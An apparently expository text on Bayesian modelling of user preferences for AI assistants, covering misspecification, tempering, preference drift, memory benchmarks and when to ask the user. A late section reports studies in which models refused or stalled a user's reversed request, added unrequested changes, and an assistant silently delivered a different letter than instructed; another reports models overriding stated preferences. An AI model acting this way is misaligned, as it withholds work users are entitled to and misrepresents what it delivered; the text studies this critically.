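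Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulates, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses that are least wrong, even though none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much richer models and measured wrongness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-score that a hypothesis loses compared with the true probabilities. For Mara, the divergence is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one. Each choice therefore adds an average of 0.067 to the log-odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis, for an average total of 6.7 after 100 choices.

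Berk also pointed out that the posterior may never settle if two hypotheses are equally wrong. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the list contains 60% and 40%. Each choice multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of one or the other, so the odds drift at random. After 100 choices, there is a 37% chance that the system will assign at least 98% probability to one of them, and it may later assign just as much to the other.

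The best remedy is a better list of hypotheses. A Beta distribution covers every rate from 0 to 1, and after the same 100 choices it would centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. But it still could not represent a preference that depends on the device, and every other representation also leaves something out.

A designer can prepare for this by adding a "none of these" hypothesis, which also needs likelihoods. A simple choice is to have it treat every rate of choosing brief answers as equally likely. Suppose it starts with a probability of 5% and the other two hypotheses share the rest. If Mara picked the brief answer 20 times in a row, the probability of "none of these" would rise to 86%. If half her choices were brief, it would reach only 9% after 100 choices and 78% after 300, because one of the other hypotheses predicts a rate of 40%, which is close to 50%. The added hypothesis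 therefore helps detect large errors quickly but small ones slowly. Its predictions are also vague, and if it becomes the most probable, someone still has to work out what the other hypotheses missed.

### Contradictions that look like precision

Suppose the system represents how much Mara likes jokes as a weight, with a Gaussian for each piece of evidence. One of her reactions suggests a weight of −2 and another a weight of 2, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying the two Gaussians gives a mean of 0 and a variance of

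1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

The system is now more certain than it was after either reaction, but neither reaction supports its estimate. The formula ignores how far apart the reactions are. Contradictory choices shrink the variance in Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization for the same reason.

The calculation is correct if Mara has one fixed weight and each reaction is a noisy measurement of it with the stated variance. But under those assumptions, two measurements would differ by 4 or more only about once in 200 cases, so it is more plausible that an assumption is wrong. Mara may like jokes in some situations and hate them in others, or she may have been reacting to something else in one of the two cases.

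One remedy is to increase the variance when observations disagree more than expected from their variances. A common method adds up the squared distances from the mean, each divided by its observation's variance, and divides the total by one less than the number of observations. Here that gives (4 + 4) / 1 = 8, and multiplying the pooled variance by 8 raises it to 4. The mean is still 0, but both reactions are now only one standard deviation away. With two observations, this factor is very uncertain, and if they disagreed by chance, the correction makes the estimate less precise than it should be. If indifference is implausible, the two-peaked mixture from the earlier joke example is still the better choice.

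### A wrong account of how people choose

The likelihoods depend on an assumed model of how preferences lead to behavior, and nobody has a fully accurate model. Suppose a detailed answer takes Mara five extra minutes today and saves her six minutes tomorrow. The system assumes that she values a minute tomorrow at 0.9 of a minute today, so the detailed answer should be worth 6 × 0.9 − 5 = 0.4 minutes to her. She actually values it at 0.8, which makes the answer worth −0.2. After enough of her choices, the system will attribute the 0.6-minute difference to a dislike of detail that she doesn't have. It will then shorten answers even when the detail would help her immediately.

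Researchers study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants, expressed as a reward function, from what they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an error in the model of human behavior, however small, can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. The construction used in the proof is contrived, though, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

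Their second result is more encouraging. On average over possible datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behavior

This holds if behavior depends on the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. The value c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, so a designer can't assume it holds.

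Their experiments fit the encouraging result. In small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a more distant goal, while underestimating either the randomness of their moves or the value of the future. Small errors in the assumed behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers shifted the assumed behavior towards a model trained on these games, the error in the inferred reward fell. But they moved straight towards the right answer, which a designer can't do without knowing it, and the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad.

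Other proofs are less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors each common model of behavior can contain and still lead to correct inferences, given unlimited data. The softmax formula recovers the right ranking of all possible courses of action only if nothing except β, the rationality parameter, is wrong. If the system needs only the best course of action, the formula works for anyone who picks the best option most often. The assumption that people always choose the best option tolerates no errors.

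In that result, a wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. With limited data, though, a β that is too high can make a system far too certain of a correct ranking.

Mistakes about how people value the future are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ, the value of a reward one step later relative to now, can lead to a very wrong reward. The reason is that many rewards produce the same behavior. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, this change to the reward leaves behavior as it was:

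new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

If the system's γ is off by 0.01, a term of 0.01 × Φ fails to cancel, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. A small error in the system's assumptions about how people expect their actions to turn out has a similar effect.

These proofs concern the worst case among all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by numerical distance, because weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but imply opposite preferences. Both objections are fair, although someone with such weak preferences loses little when the system gets them backwards. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of the worst cases, as long as the true one is still included.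 For user models, this favors a list of plausible preferences over a search through every reward that fits.

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that treating a biased person as merely noisy made inference much worse. Modeling the right type of bias often improved inference a lot, even when the assumed strength was wrong. A designer who suspects that Mara gives too little weight to the future should therefore include that bias in the likelihoods, even if its strength is a rough estimate. The system can't simply learn both the bias and the preference from her choices. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both from one dataset just by looking for the simplest joint explanation. It also needs other evidence, such as her answer when asked why she chose the short version.

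### Checking for surprises

A posterior compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. To detect that, the system can run a predictive check, which calculates what data its current beliefs predict and measures how unusual the actual data would be if those beliefs were correct.

In the example with the two wrong rates, the system ends up nearly certain that Mara picks the brief answer 40% of the time. If that were true, she would pick it 50 or more times out of 100 with a probability of about 3%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If the pattern continued to 150 out of 300, that probability would drop to about 0.03%. Comparing the two rates only with each other doesn't reveal this poor fit, and the system would grow more certain of the 40% rate as the pattern continued.

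The check has to test the right feature of the data. Suppose 45 of Mara's 50 choices on her phone are brief, but only 5 of 50 at her desk. A Beta distribution that ignores the device correctly predicts the total of 50 brief choices out of 100. Splitting the choices by device shows the problem, because at a constant rate of 50%, the chance of 45 or more brief choices out of 50 is about two in a billion.

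Checking many features also produces false alarms. With 20 independent checks that each go off 5% of the time by chance, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. In a service with a million users, even a check with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about a thousand people. It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by widening the distribution or asking a question than to treat it as proof of a particular fault.

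### Giving the evidence less weight

A more general remedy is to give all the evidence less weight, as the constant α can in the log-odds formula for forecasting. Statisticians call this tempering, and it amounts to raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new probability ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the system never learns. A power of 0.2 makes five observations count as much as one normally would. The table shows its effect on the examples so far, including Mara's three choices, where the assumptions were right.

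| Example | Ordinary updating | With power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One clue counted five times | 99.6% "brief" | 75%, the correct answer |
| Hypothesis with a prior of zero | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong rates of 70% and 40%, after 100 choices | 99.9% for 40% | 79% for 40% |
| Reactions at −2 and 2 | Mean 0, variance 0.5 | Mean 0, variance 2.5 |
| Mara's three choices, correct assumptions | 79% "depends on the task" | 40% |

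Tempering corrects the double counting exactly, but only because the power happens to match the number of copies. It can't change a probability of zero. If the rates are wrong, tempering only delays the error, and the system returns to 99.9% confidence after 500 choices in the same proportion.

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 can do more when the list contains a good hypothesis that ordinary updating fails to find. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* using regression, which predicts a number from several variables. Only four of the 50 available variables mattered. The model assumed equal noise everywhere, but half the data points had no noise at all. Ordinary updating shifted towards needlessly complex formulas and predicted badly. It was also overconfident, because its actual errors were larger than it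 predicted. It recovered only with a very large sample, and needed an even larger one with 100 variables. With a suitable power below 1, the predictions were good.

The same experiment shows how a predictive check can expose the fault. After about 90 observations, something had happened that had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰ (about one in ten trillion) under the model's own assumptions.

### Choosing the power

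A natural idea is to give the power a prior and let Bayes' rule find it. Grünwald and van Ommen tried essentially this in a related experiment. It did best of all the methods when the model was right and broke down when the model was wrong. Their alternative, SafeBayes, chooses the power by testing predictions:

1. Pick a set of candidate powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, updating with that power.
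3. Before each new observation, score every hypothesis on how well it predicts that observation, and average the scores using the current probabilities.
4. Choose the power with the best total score.

Step 3 scores each hypothesis and then averages the scores, whereas ordinary Bayesian methods average the hypotheses' forecasts and then score the result. This matters because a blend of bad hypotheses can forecast well even when each of them is far from the truth. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong.

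Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", but they cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary updating on several real datasets. None of their own experiments involved people's preferences.

The power of 0.2 used for Mara's 100 choices was arbitrary, and SafeBayes would not have selected it. If her choices alternate between brief and detailed, SafeBayes selects a power of 1, because the 40% hypothesis predicts better than the 70% one and ordinary updating reaches it fastest. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the method selects a power well below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. It therefore doesn't correct a posterior that concentrates quickly on a false hypothesis. In the supplement to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen confirm that tempering can't solve every problem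 of this kind. The remedy for Mara's case is still a better list of hypotheses.

SafeBayes also needs a long run of data, and an assistant may have only a handful of Mara's choices. A designer can instead choose one power for all users by replaying earlier users' histories and checking which power best predicts each next choice. That power will suit typical users better than unusual ones. If the main concern is repeated evidence, the correlation formula gives a power directly.

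A low power slows learning unnecessarily when the assumptions were right. Suppose Mara really does pick the brief answer 40% of the time, and the system is again comparing 40% with 70%. Each choice adds an average of 0.19 to the log-odds, so ordinary updating needs about 15 choices to reach 95%, while updating with a power of 0.2 needs about 77. During the extra 62 choices, the assistant would keep hedging or asking about something it had enough evidence to know.

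## Keeping the model current when preferences change

The updating rules so far assume that Mara's preference stays fixed, so a choice from last spring counts as much as one from this morning. When her preference changes, a model built on that assumption takes longer to catch up the more evidence it already has about her.

Suppose Mara picks the brief answer in 18 of her first 20 choices. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the system's estimate of how often she prefers brief answers becomes Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.07. She then starts a new job and from then on wants brief answers only 10% of the time. After 60 more choices, six of them brief, the estimate is Beta(25, 57), with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The system is now more confident than it was before she changed, but its estimate is three times the true rate because a quarter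 of the choices it has counted predate the change.

A system that considers only a short list of hypotheses can be even slower to update. If it started with even odds between "brief" and "detailed" and used the likelihoods from Mara's three choices, then after 50 brief choices it would need to see 37 detailed ones in a row before "detailed" became more probable. If she stopped using the assistant for six months, the system's certainty wouldn't fall at all.

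Outdated evidence can be worse than none. The newsletter article *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports another group's test in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Discounting old evidence

The simplest remedy is to shrink the weight of all earlier evidence by a constant factor λ whenever new evidence arrives. Unlike tempering, this takes more weight from older evidence than from recent evidence. For a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1), the rule is

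new a = 1 + λ × (old a − 1) + x

new b = 1 + λ × (old b − 1) + (1 − x)

where x is 1 if Mara picks the brief answer and 0 if she picks the detailed one. With λ = 0.95, a choice loses half its weight after about 14 more choices. If her rarer choices are evenly spread, the system ends the example above with a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 8 points. The true rate of 0.10 is now within one standard deviation of the estimate, instead of four.

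The drawback of discounting is that the system never has more than 20 choices' worth of evidence, since 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. If Mara's preferences never change, it will stay about as uncertain as the undiscounted system was after her first 20 choices, however long she uses it.

The right λ depends on what the system is predicting. *WASP* (2026), which presents a method for adapting a language model to one user over time, compares how well different parts of a user's history predict that user. In both datasets, the most recent part worked best, and even the oldest part worked better than another user's history. The oldest part's advantage over another user's history was about half as large as the most recent part's in one dataset, but only 7% as large in the other. Deleting old evidence would have discarded useful information in the first dataset but very little in the second.

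A designer can also apply λ once a month instead of once per choice, so that evidence loses weight even while Mara is away. Neither version includes an explicit probability that her preferences have changed, but the next method does.

### A constant chance of change

Suppose the system is 90% confident that Mara prefers brief answers and assumes a 3% chance each month that this preference changes. If it hears nothing from her for six months, its confidence should fall to

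0.9 × 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.75

This is a simple case of a hidden Markov model, in which a state that nobody observes directly changes with a fixed probability at each step and produces noisy evidence. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes inspiration from such models in describing an assistant's memory as tracking a hidden and changing user.

The formula leaves out people who switch from preferring detail to preferring brevity. If that switch is as likely as the reverse, the probability that Mara prefers brief answers after six months is 78%. The gap between the two estimates grows with time. After two years of silence, the simple formula gives 43%, even if 70% of all users prefer brief answers and the system has no reason to think Mara is unusual. It is better to let the estimate drift towards the population prior than towards zero.

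Allowing for the chance that preferences change also limits how much old evidence can accumulate. Even if the system was practically certain last month that Mara preferred brevity, it is only 97% certain now. One detailed choice reduces that to 80%, and a second reduces it to 34%. The accumulating system needed 37 detailed choices. If Mara hasn't changed, two detailed choices in a row would mislead the faster system, but with a 10% chance of a detailed choice each time, the chance that any given pair are both detailed is only 1%.

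The 3% is an assumption, and no single rate fits everything in a profile. An allergy rarely goes away, while someone's favorite podcast may change after a month. A designer can estimate a separate rate for each kind of preference by surveying the same users repeatedly, as long as the estimate allows for people who answer inconsistently even though their preferences haven't changed.

### A jump in uncertainty after an event

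Some changes have a visible cause. Suppose Mara mentions that her mother is moving into a care home, and the designer assumes a 20% chance that such an event changes how much detail she wants. The system's confidence in "brief" should then fall at once:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72

That is as much doubt as the monthly rate would add in about seven months. "Brief" is still the most likely preference, at 72%, but the estimate will change faster if she now wants detail. If the remaining 28% all goes to "detailed", a single detailed choice lowers "brief" to 24%. Without the jump, the same choice would have lowered it only from 90% to 53%.

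The method requires judging which preferences an event affects. The care home may change how Mara wants medical and financial questions answered, but it has little to do with how she likes her coffee. A system that applied the 20% to every preference after every event would be down to 29% on all of them after five events, losing most of the information it had gathered. Some events, such as a hurried week, may change a preference only temporarily, so the system should be able to return to the older one.

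### How often events change what people want

The 20% was another assumption, and there is little data to replace it with. The best comes from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, risk and work style, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six again.

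For 470 events, the experience had taken place or was underway and all the ratings were available. After 17.5% of these events (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%), two to five of the six linked preferences had moved by at least three points.

The 17.5% is a rate per event, so using it for each preference would make the system underconfident. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.6 of the six preferences moved that far, so the chance for any one linked preference was about 8%. It would be somewhat higher if the count included events after which only one preference moved, or all six. If the system used 8% instead of 20%, Mara's event would lower its confidence from 90% to 83%.

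The 17.5% figure also depends heavily on what counts as a change. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events qualify, but with four points only 6.6% do. Some of this movement would have happened without any event, because people don't rate things the same way twice. Li and colleagues could have used the planned events that participants cancelled or delayed to measure how much, but they left those events out of this estimate. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. So 17.5% is a reasonable order of magnitude for how often ratings shift around a planned event, but it doesn't isolate what the event caused.

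### Models that miss an implied change

Li and colleagues used the survey to set how often preferences change in a benchmark of 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. When a life event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference in that conversation. The user sometimes expresses it in later ones. One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, first wants emotional support through stories, but after several events wants step-by-step plans. When this user asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the possible replies include an outdated answer that tells a story and the correct answer, a three-step plan.

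The benchmark has 4,245 questions with five possible replies each, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues gave 25 models the full history, which averages about 163,000 tokens, or the length of a 400-page book. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly.

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Five models first answered 45,006 candidate questions without seeing the history, and the benchmark kept only the 9% that all five got wrong. This filter removes questions that a model could answer by picking the reply that looks best in general. In the remaining questions, however, that reply is usually wrong, which pushes scores below chance. Ten of the 25 models scored under the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models got wrong, average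 accuracy rose by 12 points. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing kinds of error, but its scores don't estimate how often assistants serve their users badly.

When models answered wrongly, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they spread their errors evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%. They were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points.

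Both effects are small, and the first is uneven. Three models wrote the simulated histories. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors in the histories written by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% in the other two sets, about what chance would produce. The tested models also did badly on preferences that had never changed, averaging 27.9% accuracy, so most errors on this benchmark are not specifically failures to update.

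A smaller experiment isolates the update better. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event, or later expressed the new preference. They tested two much newer models on these conversations, then repeated the test with one added sentence in which the user stated the change outright.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
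|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant text didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, and a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference worked nearly as well. These models had all the evidence but often failed to infer what it meant.

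People can usually make the inference. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user said about the event, then chose among the same five preferences, and the majority picked the intended one in 87% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew which event mattered and didn't have to match a preference to a reply. Difficulty with that matching explains some of the models' remaining errors. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change, and when it read replies one at a time, it identified the intended style for only 82% of them.

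HorizonBench scores only which reply a model picks. A model that lowered its confidence in the old preference from 90% to 50% would get no credit if it still picked the reply that fit that preference, so the scores don't measure whether models became less certain.

### Searching the history for the change

Many assistants search the user's history for passages related to the current question and give only those to the model. Li and colleagues tested four such methods with five models on the questions about changed preferences, and each method made every model less accurate than it was with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%.

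Keyword search can miss an event that changes a preference, because the event and the preference may have no words in common. For example, a search for answer styles won't find a message about becoming a chief executive. Keyword search retrieved the conversation with the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

A system therefore has to consider the effects of an event when the user mentions it, because a later search probably won't bring it up. Having the model write notes at that point isn't enough. In the last row of the table, both models had instructions to record any preference that had changed and why, but they did worse with their notes than with the conversations. The jump in uncertainty requires less, since the system only has to recognize that a preference may have changed. It can then watch for evidence of the new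 preference, or ask the user whether the old one still holds when the stakes justify a question.

### One change can affect many memories

Chao and colleagues tested the same problem with facts and routines as well as preferences. Their benchmark, STALE, has 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. It tests each memory in three ways: whether the model recognizes that the user no longer cycles to work, whether it fulfills a request for a bike maintenance plan that assumes daily rides, and whether it suggests a suitable commute when nobody mentions the bike.

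Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. When the new remark concerned the same attribute as the old memory, such as where the user lives, it recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly and planned accordingly 71% of the time. But when a request assumed the old situation, it rejected the request only 30% of the time. When a change in one attribute affected another, as when a broken leg affects a commute, the three figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. A system can correctly answer a direct question about whether its memory is current and still act on the outdated version.

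Memory software mostly didn't help. The best existing product, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered more than half of those incorrectly. When new evidence arrived, it often found the old entry but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, which checks old memories whenever new evidence arrives and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. It also checks attributes related to the one that changed, such as the user's commute after a move to another city. With the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing changes and rejecting outdated assumptions. When it had to plan without a hint, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same team designed the test and the system,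 so others would need to confirm the gain on different data.

STALE also treats some probable changes as certain. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that had come indoors to escape dry heat and was hiding in a boot. The benchmark rejects the belief that the user lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. A system that kept a probability distribution over where the user lives would lower the probability of Portland and wait for more evidence. CUPMem's "unknown" status is a rough version of this.

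The old memory is still worth keeping. *PACMI* (2026), another memory design that tracks dependencies between entries, points out that an outdated memory can remain valid as a historical record. The cyclist will probably ride again when the leg heals. *HabitusMem* (2026) adds that overwriting an entry erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has only withdrawn. If Mara says "forget what I told you about short answers", she hasn't said that she wants long ones.

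### Old values that come back

Keeping old preferences can cause errors if the model sees them when it answers. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied conversations in which users state every change outright, for example from a visual learning style to reading. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still often answered with an old value. In a simple test with repeated updates, 331 of its 333 errors were earlier values of the item the question asked about.

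This got much worse when users mentioned the old value again close to the question. Qwen2.5-7B then returned an old value in 75.5–94.5% of cases. Some of those mentions were ambiguous enough that a person might also have read them as a return to the old preference, so Guo and colleagues ran another test in which the user clearly described the old value as no longer current. Moving that remark closer to the question, while keeping the messages otherwise the same, raised the rate of answers giving the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position.

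When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old answer, it still retained the update: linear probes assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The researchers traced the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Attention gave more weight to the old values than to the current one. Redirecting it to the current value corrected most of these errors, but this requires access to the model's internals.

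Stronger models fail when the updates are more complicated. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, though nine of its responses were cut off for length. Both models got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the current state instead of the log.

These logs are harder to follow than a user's preferences about answers, but the same remedy applies to those preferences. The system can store the full history, compute the current belief distribution from it, and give the answering model only that distribution. It may be better to leave even a note like "used to prefer brief answers" out of the prompt, since a weaker model can pick up the old preference even when it is marked as old.

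### When the model won't let the user change

An assistant can also let what it has inferred from earlier exchanges override the user's current instruction without the user's permission. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this relational schema lock-in.

In one experiment, a simulated executive talked with a model for ten rounds about having removed an employee named Alex, then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a usable message in only 4 of 45 runs, and usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. GPT-5.5 wrote one in all 45, and the other four models in 26 to 44. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could still test fulfilled all 130 requests, so the conversation history caused the resistance. Of the messages the models wrote, 36% contained changes the user hadn't requested, such as an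 added apology.

The user gave no reason for the reversal, and a human adviser might also have asked about it. But a model can have a view without enforcing it. In all 45 runs, GPT-5.5 delivered the message first, then gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation when the user invited one.

Yang then tested how such interventions affect people. In an imagined investment scenario, 360 participants wrote a letter with an AI assistant in support of a startup, and later told it to write another cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Of these, 45 sent that letter, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Only seven of the 60 sent a real cancellation, compared with 53 of 60 when the assistant did as they asked. The group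 given the suspension letter also rated the assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than one that had complied.

The participants had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter directly. Many were also undecided. Even in the group that got the letter it asked for, 43% ended up favoring suspension. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often an assistant changes what people want, but much better evidence that people may not notice when a letter departs from their instructions. When the assistant openly resisted, about half of the participants sent no letter. The share who sent one also fell, from 88% to 61%, when the assistant asked permission to give an opinion.

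Making a model better at inferring that a preference has changed may also make it more likely to override what the user has said. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written article, summarizes a December 2026 study in which nine models correctly inferred between 2% and 13% of implied changes, while people got 93% right. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised the models' accuracy by 52 points, but they also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. This second-hand summary is weak evidence for the exact numbers, though the trade-off is plausible.

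A designer can avoid much of this problem by treating the current request and the lasting preference separately. If Mara asks for a full explanation tonight, the assistant should write one, whatever her profile contains. Her request is weaker evidence of what she will want next week. If such a request is as informative as choosing a detailed answer, it lowers the probability that she prefers brief answers from 90% to 53%, and a second independent request lowers it to 12%.

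## Deciding whether to act on a preference, ask, or hedge

After Mara asked for one full explanation, the probability that she prefers brief answers fell from 90% to 53%. If the assistant answers her next question as it would have at 90%, recording the drop makes no difference to her. A belief distribution helps only if changes in its probabilities sometimes change what the assistant does. The assistant can act on the likeliest preference, ask about it, or hedge with a reply that suits several preferences.

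### A threshold for acting without asking

Suppose Mara tells the assistant to email her sister an update about the care home today, and the assistant has to choose between a brief and a detailed version. Choosing the version she wants is worth 1. Choosing the other is worth −2, because she can't take the email back. Asking her first costs 0.2 in time and attention and then gets it right, so asking is worth 0.8. If p is the probability of the likelier preference, acting on it is worth

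p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

Acting is worth more than 0.8 only when p is above 2.8 / 3, or about 93%. At 53%, it is worth −0.41, so the assistant should ask.

The rule gains most when the system is nearly certain about most people. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to "brief" for nine users in ten and 55% for the tenth. Acting without asking is worth an average of 0.84, asking everyone is worth 0.80, and asking only the tenth is worth 0.95. A system that stored the same label for all ten couldn't identify which user to ask.

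The rule also depends on calibration. If a system is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, it will act without asking and get an average of 0.4, half of what it would have got by asking.

Users' answers can be wrong too. For example, people's choices of flights often failed to match the ratings they had given. If Mara's answer matches what she really wants 90% of the time, asking is worth only 0.5, and the threshold falls to 83%.

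### How the stakes move the threshold

For other stakes, the threshold is

1 − (cost of asking) / (value if right − value if wrong)

The values in this table are illustrative. Asking costs 0.2 in every row.

| Decision | Value if right | Value if wrong | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary reply | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Email to her sister | 1 | −2 | 93% |
| Non-refundable flight | 1 | −20 | 99% |

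No single cut-off suits all three. With a cut-off of 90%, the assistant would ask about the length of a reply when it was 85% sure, which wastes Mara's time. It would also book the flight when it was 95% sure, where acting is worth −0.05 and asking is worth 0.8. If being wrong does less harm than asking, the formula gives a negative threshold, so the assistant should never ask.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in experiments reported in *Value of Information*. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the best fixed rule was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At 0.10 the best cut-off was 50%, and at 0.20 it was best to ask nothing.

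### What a question is worth

The threshold covers one question about one preference. To choose among several questions, a system can use the value of information, which measures how much an answer would improve the decision on average:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The system can calculate it for each candidate question as follows:

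1. List the possible answers and estimate the probability of each from the current belief distribution.
2. For each answer, update the distribution and find the best action.
3. Average the values of those actions, weighted by the probabilities of the answers.
4. Subtract the value of the best action now, then the cost of asking.
5. Ask the question with the highest result, or act if no result is above zero.

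At 53% confidence, the best action for the email has an expected value of −0.41 without asking and 1 once the user answers, so the answer adds 1.41. At 95% confidence, the answer adds only 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking.

A question that removes less uncertainty can be more valuable. Suppose the assistant is buying Mara a train ticket. She is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one would be a loss of 0.1. There is also a 10% chance that her plans will change. A cheap, fixed ticket would lose her 10 if they change, while a flexible ticket would waste 2 if they don't. By the usual measure of information, the seat question resolves about twice as much uncertainty. But it is worth only 0.05, while asking about her plans is worth 1, because the answer would prevent the expected loss on a cheap ticket. If each question counts as a loss of 0.2, the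 assistant should ask about her plans and pick a seat without asking.

These calculations cover a single decision. If the email question will come up ten times, acting at 95% confidence is worth 8.5 in total, but asking once and using the answer every time is worth 9.8. This holds only if the answer applies all ten times. If Mara's wishes vary from one email to the next, the assistant learns little about the other nine from one answer.

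Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's answers to closed questions. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty, without needing a separate cut-off for each. It did badly in the guessing game when the penalty was high. At 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0, so it had overestimated what its questions would achieve. Poor calibration is a plausible cause, since the models' probabilities were less reliable for the diagnoses. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

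### Choosing questions for a new user

With a new user, a system has almost no evidence about preferences and many questions it could ask. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by learning from earlier users which preferences tend to occur together. Their method, CAPE, keeps a probability distribution over a hidden description of the new user and updates it with Bayes' rule after every answer, so each answer also changes the predictions for preferences CAPE hasn't asked about.

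CAPE asks the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the user now − average uncertainty after the answer

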